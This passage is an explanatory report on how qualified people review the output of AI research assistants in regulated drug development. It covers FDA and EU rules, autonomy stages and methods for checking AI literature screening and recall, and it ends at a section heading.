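# Human Oversight of AI Research Assistants in Regulated Life-Science Work

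## What do these assistants do, and when is the work regulated?

An AI research assistant is software that uses a language model to search literature, analyse data or draft findings for a scientist. Drug companies, contract laboratories and universities use them for work that can take a trained person days or weeks, such as reading hundreds of papers about a disease or comparing the genes and proteins of patients with those of healthy people. Many newer assistants are agents, meaning they plan several steps and use tools, such as search or code, with little instruction between steps.

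Some of this work informs decisions that the law regulates, such as whether a new drug may be tested in people for the first time. Drug development has legally backed "good practice" rules for laboratory, clinical, manufacturing and drug-safety work, known collectively as GxP. Human oversight means a qualified person checks the assistant's output and takes responsibility for it. How much checking the law requires depends mostly on what the output is used for.

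In an invented but ordinary case, a team wants to know whether a gene is a safe and promising drug target, meaning that a drug acting on the gene or its protein would probably help patients without doing them much harm. The team asks an assistant, which screens 9,060 papers and keeps 60, analyses samples from 12 patients and 12 healthy controls, and returns a table of 200 claims about the target. One row might read "more active in diseased tissue, twofold, high confidence, three papers".

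### Searching and summarising the literature

The literature half of that job has four steps. The assistant searches databases for papers that might be relevant and screens out those that aren't (here, 9,000). It then extracts facts such as the species, dose and effect size from the rest, and summarises those facts in prose or a table.

A language model on its own answers from patterns it learned in training, and it can cite a paper that doesn't exist. Builders therefore add retrieval, in which software first fetches passages from a real collection and the model writes its answer from them. Staff at the Swiss drug company Roche describe one such system, DiscoVerse, in unusual detail in *From Archives to Decisions* (Zheng, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025). DiscoVerse answers questions about old drug programmes from 15,762 PDF files, which cover 180 molecules with about 10,000 pages per molecule.

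When a scientist asks what the first human dose of a drug was, DiscoVerse classifies the question and breaks it into smaller queries. It searches by both exact terms and meaning, so it can find a 1980s report that uses different vocabulary. One model then scores each passage's relevance from 0 to 1, and a language model checks the passage separately. The system keeps only passages that score above 0.7 and pass the language model's check. It drafts short findings from those passages, a supervisor agent merges them, and a final agent sorts them into the fields of a template that Roche's scientists helped design.

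A passage that scores 0.69 is not used in the answer, and the scientist who reads the answer has no reason to suspect that the passage exists unless they check the log.

### Analysing molecular data

Multi-omics is the joint analysis of several kinds of large-scale molecular data, such as genes, gene activity and proteins. An assistant that does this work starts with quality control, which removes failed samples or measurements. It then normalises the data. One sample may show higher readings than another only because the machine read more material from it, so the assistant adjusts the readings to make the samples comparable.

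Statistical testing then checks whether each gene's activity differs between patients and controls by more than chance would produce. Humans have about 20,000 genes, so a 5% threshold would flag around 1,000 of them even if the disease changed nothing, and a sound analysis has to correct for that. The last step is pathway interpretation, in which the assistant looks for biological processes that involve more of the genes that passed than one would expect. This step turns a finding such as "these 80 genes are more active" into a claim such as "inflammation drives the disease", and it probably leaves the most room for judgement.

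Ordinary software, not the language model, does the arithmetic in all of this work. The model writes code or a structured request, the software runs it, and the result comes back as text, which the model uses to generate the next step. This is called tool use. Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026) describes one example, a general-purpose biomedical agent. Computer scientist Jure Leskovec's group at Stanford built Biomni with 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. *Science* published the work in July 2026, and the university says more than 10,000 labs use a prototype.

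*Biomni*, an earlier preprint by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes a run that took just over five hours. A scientist gave the agent a published dataset on the developing human skeleton, with measurements from 336,162 cell nuclei, and asked which genes control which others. The agent planned and ran ten stages, including loading and preparing the data, inferring a network of regulating genes, pruning the network, checking it against measurements of which stretches of DNA were accessible, and writing a report. When code failed, the agent debugged it on a smaller sample of the data. It saved its code, figures and logs in a folder for inspection.

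The report recovered known regulators of bone formation and listed some regulators as new. Huang and colleagues themselves point out that one of these, PBX1, was already well established in skeletal biology.

### What a structured insight leaves out

A structured insight is an agent's conclusion delivered as a table, score, ranking or graph instead of as raw evidence. The format is useful because nobody can hold 60 papers and 24 sets of molecular data in their head, but a table cell has very little room for the conditions under which its value is true. The PBX1 label is a small example of this general problem.

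In the Roche evaluation, DiscoVerse gave the first human dose of a drug as 100 mg/kg, a dose that monkeys had received. In another answer, it reported that healthy volunteers had taken 0.75 mg/kg, when that dose was only planned and no human had yet taken the drug. In a column headed "first human dose", 0.75 mg/kg would look like a correct entry. Zheng and colleagues attribute such errors to lost context rather than invention, although their list of examples includes one made-up side effect.

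Molecular and sensor data have the same weakness. In another Biomni case, a researcher supplied 458 files of glucose and temperature readings from 30 people, and the agent reported that body temperature rose after meals by an average of 2.19 °C. The median was 1.10 °C, and individual values ranged from a slight fall to a rise of 15.56 °C. No one's body temperature rises by 15.56 °C after a meal. A sensor that came off and was put back on seems a likelier explanation, and a few readings like that would also explain why the average is twice the median. Plotting the raw readings from the participant with the 15.56 °C rise would likely have settled the question within a minute. The preprint presents the spread as a sign that people have different metabolic types. Stanford University's announcement features what appears to be the same analysis and gives its time as 40 minutes, compared with Leskovec's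 estimate of 60 hours or more by hand.

For the invented target table, the missing material includes:

- the 9,000 rejected papers and the reason for each rejection
- the species, tissue and dose behind each claim
- any samples that the agent dropped from the 24, and how it normalised the rest
- the analyses it tried before the one it reported

Even a correct row doesn't prove that the work behind it was sound. *BiomniBench*, which describes a test suite for biomedical agents, argues that a right answer can come from memorisation or from faulty reasoning that reaches the right number by chance.

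### From discovery to submission

At first the table of 200 claims only helps the team choose a project, and no GxP rules apply. The line is fairly clear in American law. Good laboratory practice (GLP), the rules for safety studies outside the human body, covers experiments that study a "test article", usually the candidate drug, to determine its safety. *Definitions*, a page from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), quotes the exclusion for "basic exploratory studies" that look for any potential utility. The team doesn't have a drug yet. If row 143 is wrong, the company loses time and money but breaks none of these rules.

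GLP begins once chemists have made a compound and a laboratory tests its safety in animals or cells for the regulator. The target table is still not a GLP study, but it may well shape one, because toxicologists can use a row about the gene's activity in the liver to decide which organ to watch. Agents also work at this stage. In an interview with Singh, the toxicology researcher Srijit Seal, who builds such agents at the company Human Chemical, described systems that assemble a full hypothesis for why a compound harmed a particular species. If an agent analyses tissue data from the study itself, its files may become part of the study record, because GLP treats the original records needed to reconstruct and evaluate the report as raw data.

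Good clinical practice (GCP) applies once trials in people begin, where the table might influence whom the trial excludes or which blood marker the doctors measure. After approval, good pharmacovigilance practice (GVP) requires the company to keep watching for harm, partly by reading the medical literature. The assistant that screened 9,060 papers for the discovery team could do almost the same task here, but a paper it wrongly discards may describe a patient whom the drug injured.

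| Stage | What the target table or the assistant does there | Rule set that begins |
|---|---|---|
| Early discovery | Helps the team choose a target | None of GxP |
| Safety studies in animals and cells | Suggests which organs to watch; may analyse study data | GLP |
| Clinical trials | Informs exclusions and choice of markers | GCP |
| Manufacturing | Seldom matters for a target table | Good manufacturing practice (GMP) |
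| Drug-safety monitoring | Screens new papers for reports of harm | GVP |
| Submission to a regulator | Supplies claims or helps draft the text | No GxP set of its own; guidance on AI applies |

Submissions cut across these stages, because a company sends files to the regulator before the first trial and again before it may sell the drug. Regulators have written guidance on AI with this moment in mind. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft with no binding force, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development* lists it as still awaiting a final version in 2026. It turns on the context of use, meaning the specific question an AI output helps to answer and the part it plays in the decision. The draft covers AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety,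 effectiveness or quality. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), it leaves out drug discovery and also the mechanics of drafting a submission. (Anyone who looks these documents up should know that FDA now writes "super intelligence", or SI, for AI, under an executive order that applies to all federal agencies.)

A table produced during discovery may turn up in a submission two years later. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) addresses this case more directly than the FDA draft does. In its reflection paper on AI, as summarised in LexBlog's *EMA Adopts Reflection Paper on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the EMA asks companies to follow the principles for non-clinical development whenever AI results from discovery form part of the evidence for review. The most natural reading of the FDA draft is that the original use remains out of scope but the new use is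 in scope, because the claim now supports a judgement about safety. On that reading, an assistant is in scope when it supplies a paragraph's claim about liver toxicity but not when it tidies the paragraph's wording, even if it does both in the same chat. Covington's *10 Practical Takeaways From FDA's Biopharma AI Guidance* (2025) adds that the draft doesn't directly settle whether FDA will expect to see a company's assessment of its model.

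The discovery team can't know which of the 200 rows somebody will want later. If the team keeps only the table, whoever prepares the submission has to redo the work or trust the row without checking it.

### Validating the system and validating the answer

"Validation" has two meanings in this field, and people mix them up. System validation is documented proof that a computer system does what its intended use requires. Scientist validation is a qualified scientist's check that a particular output is correct and supported by evidence.

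AstraZeneca's ChatInvent, one of the better documented company deployments, illustrates the difference. *Democratising real-world drug discovery through agentic AI* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes this agent system, which the company has built into its discovery work. It designs molecules and plans how to make them, so it would be used after the team had picked its target. A chemist types a request in plain English, and a supervisor agent splits it up among specialised agents that run AstraZeneca's existing chemistry software.

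The developers ran into some odd faults. Agents sometimes attempted the chemistry themselves instead of calling the software. The supervisor agent sometimes cut off the long text strings that encode molecules when passing them on, so the next agent received the wrong structure. Stricter instructions fixed many of the faults and newer language models fixed others, but the truncation stopped only after the developers changed how messages pass between agents.

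To catch problems like these, the team wrote 33 test questions and compared two designs of the system by putting every question to each design three times. Each change of language model took at least a week of adjusting prompts and testing. This work produces evidence about the system of the sort that formal system validation also needs. He and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are not exhaustive and don't cover different phrasings of the same question, which matters because a slight change of wording can alter what the agent does. Test questions also can't establish that row 143 is right, so someone has to check it against the papers.

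Reliable code doesn't remove that need. In *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* (Buntz, 2026), Rob Brown of Sapio Sciences, which sells electronic lab notebooks, explains that the company's agent, Elain, writes Python code to combine data instead of leaving that to the language model. A company can validate such code like traditional software. Brown argues that users will always get the same answer "as long as Elain formulates the query right". But a query that omits an older name for the gene will return the same incomplete answer every time, and that repeatability will make the answer look more reliable than it is. Brown places responsibility with the scientist who signs the record.

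### How widely scientists use them

The available surveys are informative, although they come from organisations with an interest in the result. The Pistoia Alliance, a non-profit that promotes collaboration in life-science research, polled its London conference in April 2026, with sponsorship from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks. Pistoia Alliance's *London 2026 Conference Press Release* (2026) reports that 300 industry leaders attended, but not how many answered. When asked where AI brings the greatest benefit, 54% named teams that work on regulatory submissions and reporting, 21% research analysis, 13% the automation of workflows and experiments, and 1% the wet lab, where people handle physical samples.

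The last figure probably means that 1% of respondents put the wet lab first, not that the other 99% see no value in it. Respondents seem to have picked one answer each, since the figures total 98% once the further 9% that Buntz reports for decision support is included. The 54% matters more for oversight, because it shows that respondents see the greatest benefit in work close to the regulator. Christian Baber, the Alliance's chief portfolio officer, told Buntz that companies keep a person between the model and the regulator: "Nothing goes directly from a transformer model to an agency." This arrangement, in which a qualified person must review an output before anyone uses it, is usually called human-in-the-loop.

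The two tasks in the invented example are common. Benchling, another seller of lab software, surveyed roughly 100 biotech and drug organisations in November 2025. IntuitionLabs reports that 76% used AI for literature review and 58% for identifying targets. All the organisations surveyed were already using AI in research, so the figures can't be generalised to the whole industry.

Employers can't see much of this use. Sapio Sciences surveyed 150 laboratory scientists in the United States and Europe that same month and published the results in *The Rise of the AI Lab Notebook (AILN)* (2026). The results call for some caution because the company sells an AI notebook as the remedy for the problems it found. In the survey, 77% used public tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for lab work. Of all respondents, 45% used accounts they had created themselves and 32% used company logins, so about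 58% of those using public tools did so through personal accounts. The Scientist's *Electronic Lab Notebooks Are Failing Researchers* reports that they used these accounts to interpret results and plan next steps. A company can't validate a system it doesn't know its scientists are using, and it may have no record of the questions they asked.

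## When must a person check the output, and what do the rules ask of that person?

The binding rules for drug development mostly predate AI research assistants, and they make people responsible for results, whatever tool produced them. In a footnote to its draft on AI, FDA writes that companies monitoring drug safety remain responsible for meeting the reporting rules "regardless of the technology utilized".

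In April 2026, FDA cited one of these older rules, 21 CFR 211.22(c), in a warning letter to a manufacturer. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it applied because the company had used AI-generated specifications and master production records without adequate review by its quality unit, the department that has to approve such documents (Drapeau, 2026, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*).

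Texts about AI describe the checking in more detail, but most have little or no legal force. The FDA document and PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a proposed addition on AI to the European manufacturing rules, are both drafts. The others are a European law with postponed duties and several advisory documents.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on AI credibility | Draft since January 2025; advisory even when final | AI that informs decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality |
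| EU GMP Annex 22 | Draft since July 2025; publication expected in early 2027 | AI in manufacturing |
| EMA and FDA joint principles | Published in January 2026; advisory | Drug development in general |
| Report by CIOMS, an international council of medical-science bodies | Published; advisory | AI in drug-safety monitoring |
| EU AI Act | Binding, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | AI in general, with an exemption for research |
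| ISPE GAMP guide on AI | Published; industry guidance | Computer systems in GxP work |

A final Annex 22 wouldn't be law either. The binding duties come from EU legislation, and the annex will join a collection of guidance for interpreting them (IntuitionLabs, 2026). Manufacturers outside the EU still have reason to read the annex because, as Drapeau notes, the EU expects companies that export there to meet its manufacturing standards.

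### How FDA sets the amount of checking

FDA doesn't fix one level of checking for all AI output. Its draft asks whether an output is credible, meaning whether there is enough evidence to trust the model's performance in a particular context of use. A company works this out in seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that bears on the question.
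3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for establishing that the output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

The third step, rating model risk, determines how demanding the later steps are. The rating combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes compared with the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is how severe and how probable a bad outcome would be if the answer were wrong. The company rates decision consequence independently of how it uses the model.

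FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In one, an AI model alone determines which trial participants can go home after taking a drug known to cause a life-threatening reaction. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In the other, an AI system uses images to check whether vials contain the right volume, and the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from every batch. A badly filled vial could lead to a medication error, so the consequence is high. But the measurements make the AI system's influence low, so the model risk is medium.

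A separate measurement lowers the vial system's influence. If a scientist reads an assistant's answer, finds it sensible and signs it, they have added no evidence, so under FDA's definition the model's influence hasn't changed. Finding an independent experiment that bears on the same question would add evidence and so lower that influence. FDA doesn't say this explicitly, but it seems to follow from the definition. If so, a company can't reduce a high-risk use to medium risk just by adding a signature.

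### The same table at low and high risk

The invented target table can be low risk in one context of use and high risk in another. Suppose toxicologists planning the first animal study use the table to decide whether to add some liver measurements to the standard set. That set already covers liver tissue and blood chemistry, so the study will probably reveal any serious damage even if the table is wrong. The consequence of a wrong decision is therefore low, and the table's influence is also low if the toxicologists consult earlier studies of related drugs as well. For some low-risk models, FDA may request only minimal information. A toxicologist who reads the papers behind the liver row has probably done enough.

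Now suppose row 143 lists the gene as barely active in the heart, and the company uses this row as its only reason to leave heart monitoring out of the first trial in people. If the row is wrong, a volunteer could develop a dangerous heart rhythm without anyone monitoring for it. Both ratings are high, so FDA may request a full description of the model, including its inputs, architecture, parameters and training data. FDA also expects stricter performance criteria. A company that rents a language model from a vendor can't supply much of this.

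The company would do better to copy the vial factory and measure the thing directly. If it records heart activity in the animal study and finds nothing wrong, row 143 becomes one piece of evidence among several. Its influence falls, and the model risk falls to medium. (Regulators normally expect heart data from animals before a first trial anyway, so few companies would end up relying on the row alone.)

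A company may take a different approach from the draft's if it meets the law, and there is still no sign of a final version. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the July 2026 agenda of FDA's drug centre lists 85 planned documents, including a newly added supplement on software assurance for AI-based systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations. The agenda isn't binding, and *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain. FDA encourages companies to discuss model risk with it before they have worked out a detailed plan.

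### What Annex 22 asks of a reviewer

Annex 22 would not apply to the target table, because it covers only the manufacture of medicines and their active substances. It is still useful here because it addresses the reviewer as well as the model. An inspectors' working group at EMA wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which inspectorates in many countries align their standards.

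The draft covers AI in "critical" applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It accepts only models that stay fixed during use and give identical outputs for identical inputs. PIC/S and EMA state that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In non-critical work, companies may use them if qualified and trained staff are always responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit their purpose.

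Clause 3.3 covers models that give input to a human decision. If a company has tested such a model less than it otherwise would, it has to include the operator's responsibility in the description of the intended use. It should also monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process". The company can therefore save effort on testing, but it then has to produce evidence about the operator. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari says producing this evidence is the harder part, because most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

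The idea also applies quite well to research. By the logic of clause 3.3, a company that relied on scientists to make up for limited testing, such as AstraZeneca's 33 questions, would need to know how well those scientists perform. It could give two toxicologists the same 20 rows and see whether they accept the same ones.

*The Role of Humans in the AI Age* (Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, 2026) suggests monitoring reviewers in drug-safety work by tracking the share of AI outputs they change. It also points out that a falling share could mean either that the model has improved or that the reviewers have stopped catching its mistakes.

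Clause 10.5 adds that the company should keep records of the human review. This "may imply" that somebody reviews or tests every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model.

Bhandari describes a case in which reviewing every output failed to catch a systematic error. A drug company used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from approved manufacturing procedures, and its quality team approved each rating. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products. At a packaging site, where words it associated with risk, such as "sterile", didn't appear, it rated every deviation low or medium, including some that should have been high. Each rating looked plausible to the people who approved it, and the company saw the pattern only when it compared several months of ratings by site. This is one consultant's account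 of one client, but the mechanism is believable and isn't specific to manufacturing. A scientist who checks 200 rows one at a time could also miss that the assistant has scored every paper on one tissue too low.

Clause 4.3, "No decrease", requires a model's acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. To meet such a standard for literature screening, a company would have to know what share of relevant papers its scientists used to find. Drapeau believes most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human work they want to automate. If so, they would find the clause very hard to satisfy honestly, though the measurement would be worth having even without the clause.

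### Should generative AI be barred from critical work?

The case for the bar rests on how poorly language models fit the draft's other controls. Drapeau doesn't think the fate of the bar matters much, because a qualified person has to answer for the decision either way, but sets out the difficulties clearly:

- A language model chooses each next piece of text partly by chance, so the same question can produce different answers.
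- The manufacturer has to test a model on data that played no part in its training. Companies that buy a language model usually can't inspect what it learned from.
- The manufacturer has to control every change to the model, but a vendor can alter a hosted model without the customer noticing.

The clauses on explaining a model's decisions and recording its confidence raise similar problems.

The argument from chance is probably the weakest of these. Manufacturers already control processes that vary, including everything people do by hand. And identical answers can still be wrong, as the incomplete gene query in the previous section showed.

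The argument about test data is better, but PIC/S and EMA allow a partial remedy in clause 6.1, which lets a company collect its test data after training has finished. A factory could therefore test a fixed model on deviation reports that its staff wrote after the model's release, although some of those reports might closely resemble older ones in its training data. The argument about unannounced changes seems the strongest, at least for models that a vendor hosts. A company using such a model depends on the vendor to tell it when its test results have gone out of date, whereas it could keep a downloaded model fixed by running it on its own computers.

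The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), an industry association, argued against the bar on language models in critical work in its response to the consultation. ISPE (2025) argues that risk comes in degrees and that dividing uses into critical and non-critical oversimplifies it. The draft also doesn't define "direct impact", so cautious companies might treat far too much as critical. ISPE would let manufacturers use language models in critical work after rigorous evaluation, and it recommends a graduated approach like FDA's. It adds that the bar would restrict innovation, which the new texts are meant to support, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*.

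ISPE also wants to loosen two clauses about performance and review. It suggests replacing clause 4.3's standard with one "equivalent or higher" than the procedure or test that the model replaces, and notes that AI may change a process so much that no direct comparison is possible. It considers clause 10.5 too prescriptive and proposes automated monitoring that flags unusual outputs for experts to concentrate on. Bhandari's case gives this proposal some support, because reviewing every item did not reveal the problem but looking at the data as a whole did. But an automated monitor would have caught the problem in that case only if somebody had thought to compare the sites.

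EMA is reconsidering the bar on language models in critical applications. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to notes of a February 2026 meeting (EMA, 2026). At the meeting, industry associations asked regulators to allow these uses under a robust risk-based framework, and the regulators replied that they had no current position on the points industry had raised. In a May interview with O'Connell (2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, said the drafters had to decide whether the rules could depend on a model's impact on quality and patient safety, and on how well a company can reduce the risks, instead of on the type of model.

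EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* announced a workshop on the subject. Experts presented evidence in an open session on 30 June 2026, and the drafting group reviewed it in a closed session the next day. Much of the discussion was to be about guardrails, which are controls meant to prevent, detect or contain bad output. EMA asked how much human review companies would still need with guardrails in place, and whether that review would be enough to ensure accuracy and accountability. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which "no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient". That question suggests that a narrower ban, covering only certain decisions, remains possible.

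The annex has not been published in final form. In February, EMA expected a final text by the end of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of the group that steers European regulators' work on data and AI, give early 2027 instead. Bhandari, writing in Pharmaceutical Online on 4 November, still described the annex as a consultation draft. The bar remains the published position, but the annex doesn't yet apply to anyone.

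### The joint principles, the CIOMS report and the AI Act

EMA and FDA jointly published guiding principles for good AI practice in drug development in January 2026. The principles are short and general. They include a clear context of use and oversight in proportion to risk, so they fit FDA's draft framework without adding a procedure. At the February meeting, companies welcomed the cooperation but requested templates, checklists and examples, and asked which uses of generative AI are acceptable in submissions. According to EMA, the regulators cautioned that very detailed rules may not be feasible because so much depends on context. Companies can therefore expect to keep making most of these judgements themselves.

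The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) has published an advisory report on AI in pharmacovigilance (drug-safety monitoring) that treats human oversight as one of its main principles. EMA regards the report as an important foundation for future guidance and is preparing questions and answers on the same subject, with a public consultation expected in spring 2027 (EMA, 2026). In early results from an EMA survey on what the document should cover, regulators and companies ranked human oversight first. The lack of finished guidance matters now because companies can already use an assistant to screen new papers for reports of harm.

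The EU AI Act is the only one of these texts that is binding law. Its Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people in charge can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article also specifically requires that these people be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence.

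These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as medical devices. IntuitionLabs notes that a company's obligations depend on its role and on the system's intended use. Finding drug targets isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 probably won't apply to the assistant in the invented example even after those dates.

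The Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. An agent built only for biomedical research might well qualify, but a general chatbot wouldn't, even if a scientist uses it for research. Because of the word "sole", a research agent could also lose the exemption if its owner later uses it to screen papers for drug-safety reports.

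### Five stages of autonomy

None of these texts gives a team a simple way to describe how much it has delegated. The ISPE GAMP guide on AI does. (GAMP stands for Good Automated Manufacturing Practice, a long-running series of industry guides to computer systems in regulated work.) Stockton and colleagues set out its five stages of autonomy, which look like this when applied to the target example:

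| Stage | What the AI does | In the target example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs alongside the process, and nobody bases a decision on its output | Scientists screen all 9,060 papers themselves and compare their choices with the assistant's |
| 2 | Supports decisions, and a person actively decides on every output | A scientist accepts or rejects each of the 200 rows |
| 3 | Carries out a step and makes decisions, which a user controls and corrects | The assistant discards 9,000 papers, and a scientist looks through the rejects and restores some |
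| 4 | Controls itself and alerts a person when something falls outside a set range | The assistant discards papers alone and asks only about those near the cut-off |
| 5 | Controls and corrects itself | The assistant notices that it is missing papers and changes its own cut-off |

A team should give each step its own stage, since one label for the whole job hides the steps that nobody checks. The rows of the target table are at stage 2, because a scientist looks at every one. Most teams would probably give the whole table that label, but the assistant has already made 9,000 decisions about which papers to leave out. If a scientist reviews those rejections, the screening is at stage 3. If nobody does and the assistant sends no requests for help, it has the independence of stage 4 without the alerts that are supposed to make that stage safe. The same applies to any samples that the agent dropped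 before it analysed the molecular data.

Stockton and colleagues assign stages to real uses in the same way. Many systems that extract information from drug-safety reports are at stage 2, and companies may consider stage 3 or 4 for recurring kinds of report once they have shown that the extraction is reliable. Language models that draft validation documents are typically at stage 3, and automated inspection of injectable products is usually at stage 4. A higher stage means that evidence about the system has to replace more of the checking a person would otherwise do, not that the system is better.

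### Discovery output that becomes evidence

None of these texts clearly requires anyone to check the assistant's 200 claims when it produces them. Discovery work falls outside both good laboratory practice and FDA's draft (see the previous section). Annex 22 doesn't cover it either, and Article 14 of the AI Act probably doesn't.

A claim from the table may come into scope when somebody submits it to a regulator. FDA's draft excludes AI that a company uses for efficiency, such as drafting a submission, only if that use doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. The draft's exclusion for discovery has no such condition. Even if the reused claim does come into scope, neither FDA's draft nor EMA's reflection paper explains how the discovery team should prepare for that.

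European regulators already see uses close to this boundary. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, a law firm's review, mentions AI that identifies biomarkers of safety (measurable signs that a drug may be causing harm) and generative AI that helps draft submissions and answer regulators' questions. If a company used both, a claim could pass from an early analysis into a regulatory document without any scientist looking at the original data.

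The gap may narrow, because the European Commission has proposed a Biotech Act that would require EMA to write AI guidance covering pre-clinical research as well as the later stages. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the law in June 2026, when EMA recorded that guidance for non-clinical work was "under discussion". Even a quick agreement would come too late for the tables companies are producing now.

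Even with new guidance, a company may no longer be able to examine the model, although FDA's fourth and fifth steps assume it can. By the time row 143 reaches a submission, the vendor may have replaced the language model behind the assistant several times, and testing the current version would reveal little about the one that produced the row. A scientist would then have to find the papers behind the row's claim and work out whether they support it.

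## How do scientists check an AI literature review?

To check row 143, a scientist looks up the three papers it cites and reads them. This catches two kinds of error. The assistant may have invented a reference, in which case the scientist won't find the paper. Or the paper may exist but not support the claim, perhaps because it reports measurements of the gene in mouse hearts and the row is about people.

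Reading the cited papers doesn't show whether the assistant missed or discarded other relevant ones. Row 143 lists the gene as barely active in the heart. Suppose nine papers include measurements of this, six of them showing high activity, and the assistant discarded those six. The row would cite three real papers that support it, and it would still be wrong. A missing paper is the hardest of these errors to notice because nothing in the table shows that it's missing.

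*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, recommends asking whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the intended use. These are good questions, but they don't help a reader find sources the answer left out.

Each stage of a review therefore needs its own check. The times below are rough estimates for the target example, based on one minute to read a paper's abstract (its opening summary) and five minutes to compare a row with its source.

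| Stage | Typical error | Check that finds it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The query lacks a term, so relevant papers never come back | Look for papers the team already knows | A few hours |
| Screening | The assistant discards a relevant paper | Read a random sample of the rejects | 5 hours for 300 abstracts, 79 hours for 4,750 |
| Data extraction | A value is missing, wrong or out of context | Compare every row with its paper | 17 hours for 200 rows |
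| Synthesis | The summary claims more than the studies found | An expert compares it with the studies' own results | Up to an hour for a short summary |
| Citation | The reference doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim | Open it and find the passage | 1 hour to confirm that 60 papers exist; the row check covers support |

### Papers the search never returned

Careful screening of the 9,060 papers can't find papers that the search missed, such as those that use only an older name for the gene.

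The easiest check uses papers the team already knows. A toxicologist lists 20 papers that the search should have found, and somebody looks for them among the 9,060. If two are missing, the team can often tell why from their titles or abstracts. For example, they may use a synonym that the query lacked. The team can also go through the reference lists of the 60 papers the assistant kept. If several of them cite a paper that the search didn't return, the search probably has a gap.

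Passing these checks is weaker evidence than it seems, because experts tend to remember famous papers. AI assistants may also favour well-known work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. Papers containing references that AI had probably invented also favoured prominent authors in their real references, compared with similar papers. Zhao and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and the audit can't show that an AI tool chose those real references. But if assistants do favour well-known authors, they are most likely to miss obscure papers, such as a small laboratory's report that blocking the gene harmed the heart.

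### How many relevant papers did the screening miss?

Recall, which medical studies usually call sensitivity, is the share of relevant papers that a screening step keeps. Precision is the share of kept papers that are relevant.

Precision is easy to measure. Somebody reads the 60 papers, and if 54 are relevant, precision is 90%. Recall is harder, because the team also needs to know how many relevant papers are among the 9,000 rejects, which nobody has read.

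Suppose a reviewer reads 300 rejected papers, a random one-thirtieth of the total, and finds none that are relevant. Each rejected paper had a 29 in 30 chance of being left out of the sample. If 10 of the rejected papers are relevant, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about (29/30)^10, or 71%, and if 88 are relevant, it is about 5%. So at 95% confidence, up to about 88 relevant papers may still be missing. If all 60 kept papers are relevant, recall could be as low as 60 / (60 + 88), or about 40%.

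The true number of missed papers may well be zero. The sample just isn't large enough to show it.

To show that recall is at least 95%, the team would have to rule out four or more missed papers, because the assistant kept 60 relevant papers and 60/63 is just above 95% while 60/64 is below it. If four were missed and the sample covers a share *f* of the pile, the chance that it contains none of them is about (1 − *f*)^4, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 0.53. Someone would have to read about 4,750 rejected abstracts, which would take two working weeks, without finding any relevant papers.

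Testing the assistant on papers that people have already judged relevant takes much less work. If its recall were 95%, it would keep all 59 of 59 relevant papers only about 5% of the time (0.95^59), so a team that sees it keep all 59 can be fairly confident that its recall is at least 95%. The 59 papers could come from a published review of a related gene. However, the result only applies to papers like those 59, and the published review may have been in the model's training data.

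A team can also read the rejected papers that scored closest to the assistant's cut-off. This will probably find mistakes faster than reading at random. But the team can't use it to estimate how many mistakes there are among all the rejected papers, because a paper that the assistant badly misread could have scored near the bottom.

When designers have to trade precision against recall, they should usually favour recall, because a human reviewer can remove a wrong item but can't add one they don't know about. Roche's DiscoVerse has this balance. Zheng and colleagues report recall of at least 0.99 on seven benchmark questions, with precision between 0.71 and 0.91.

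### Are human screeners any better?

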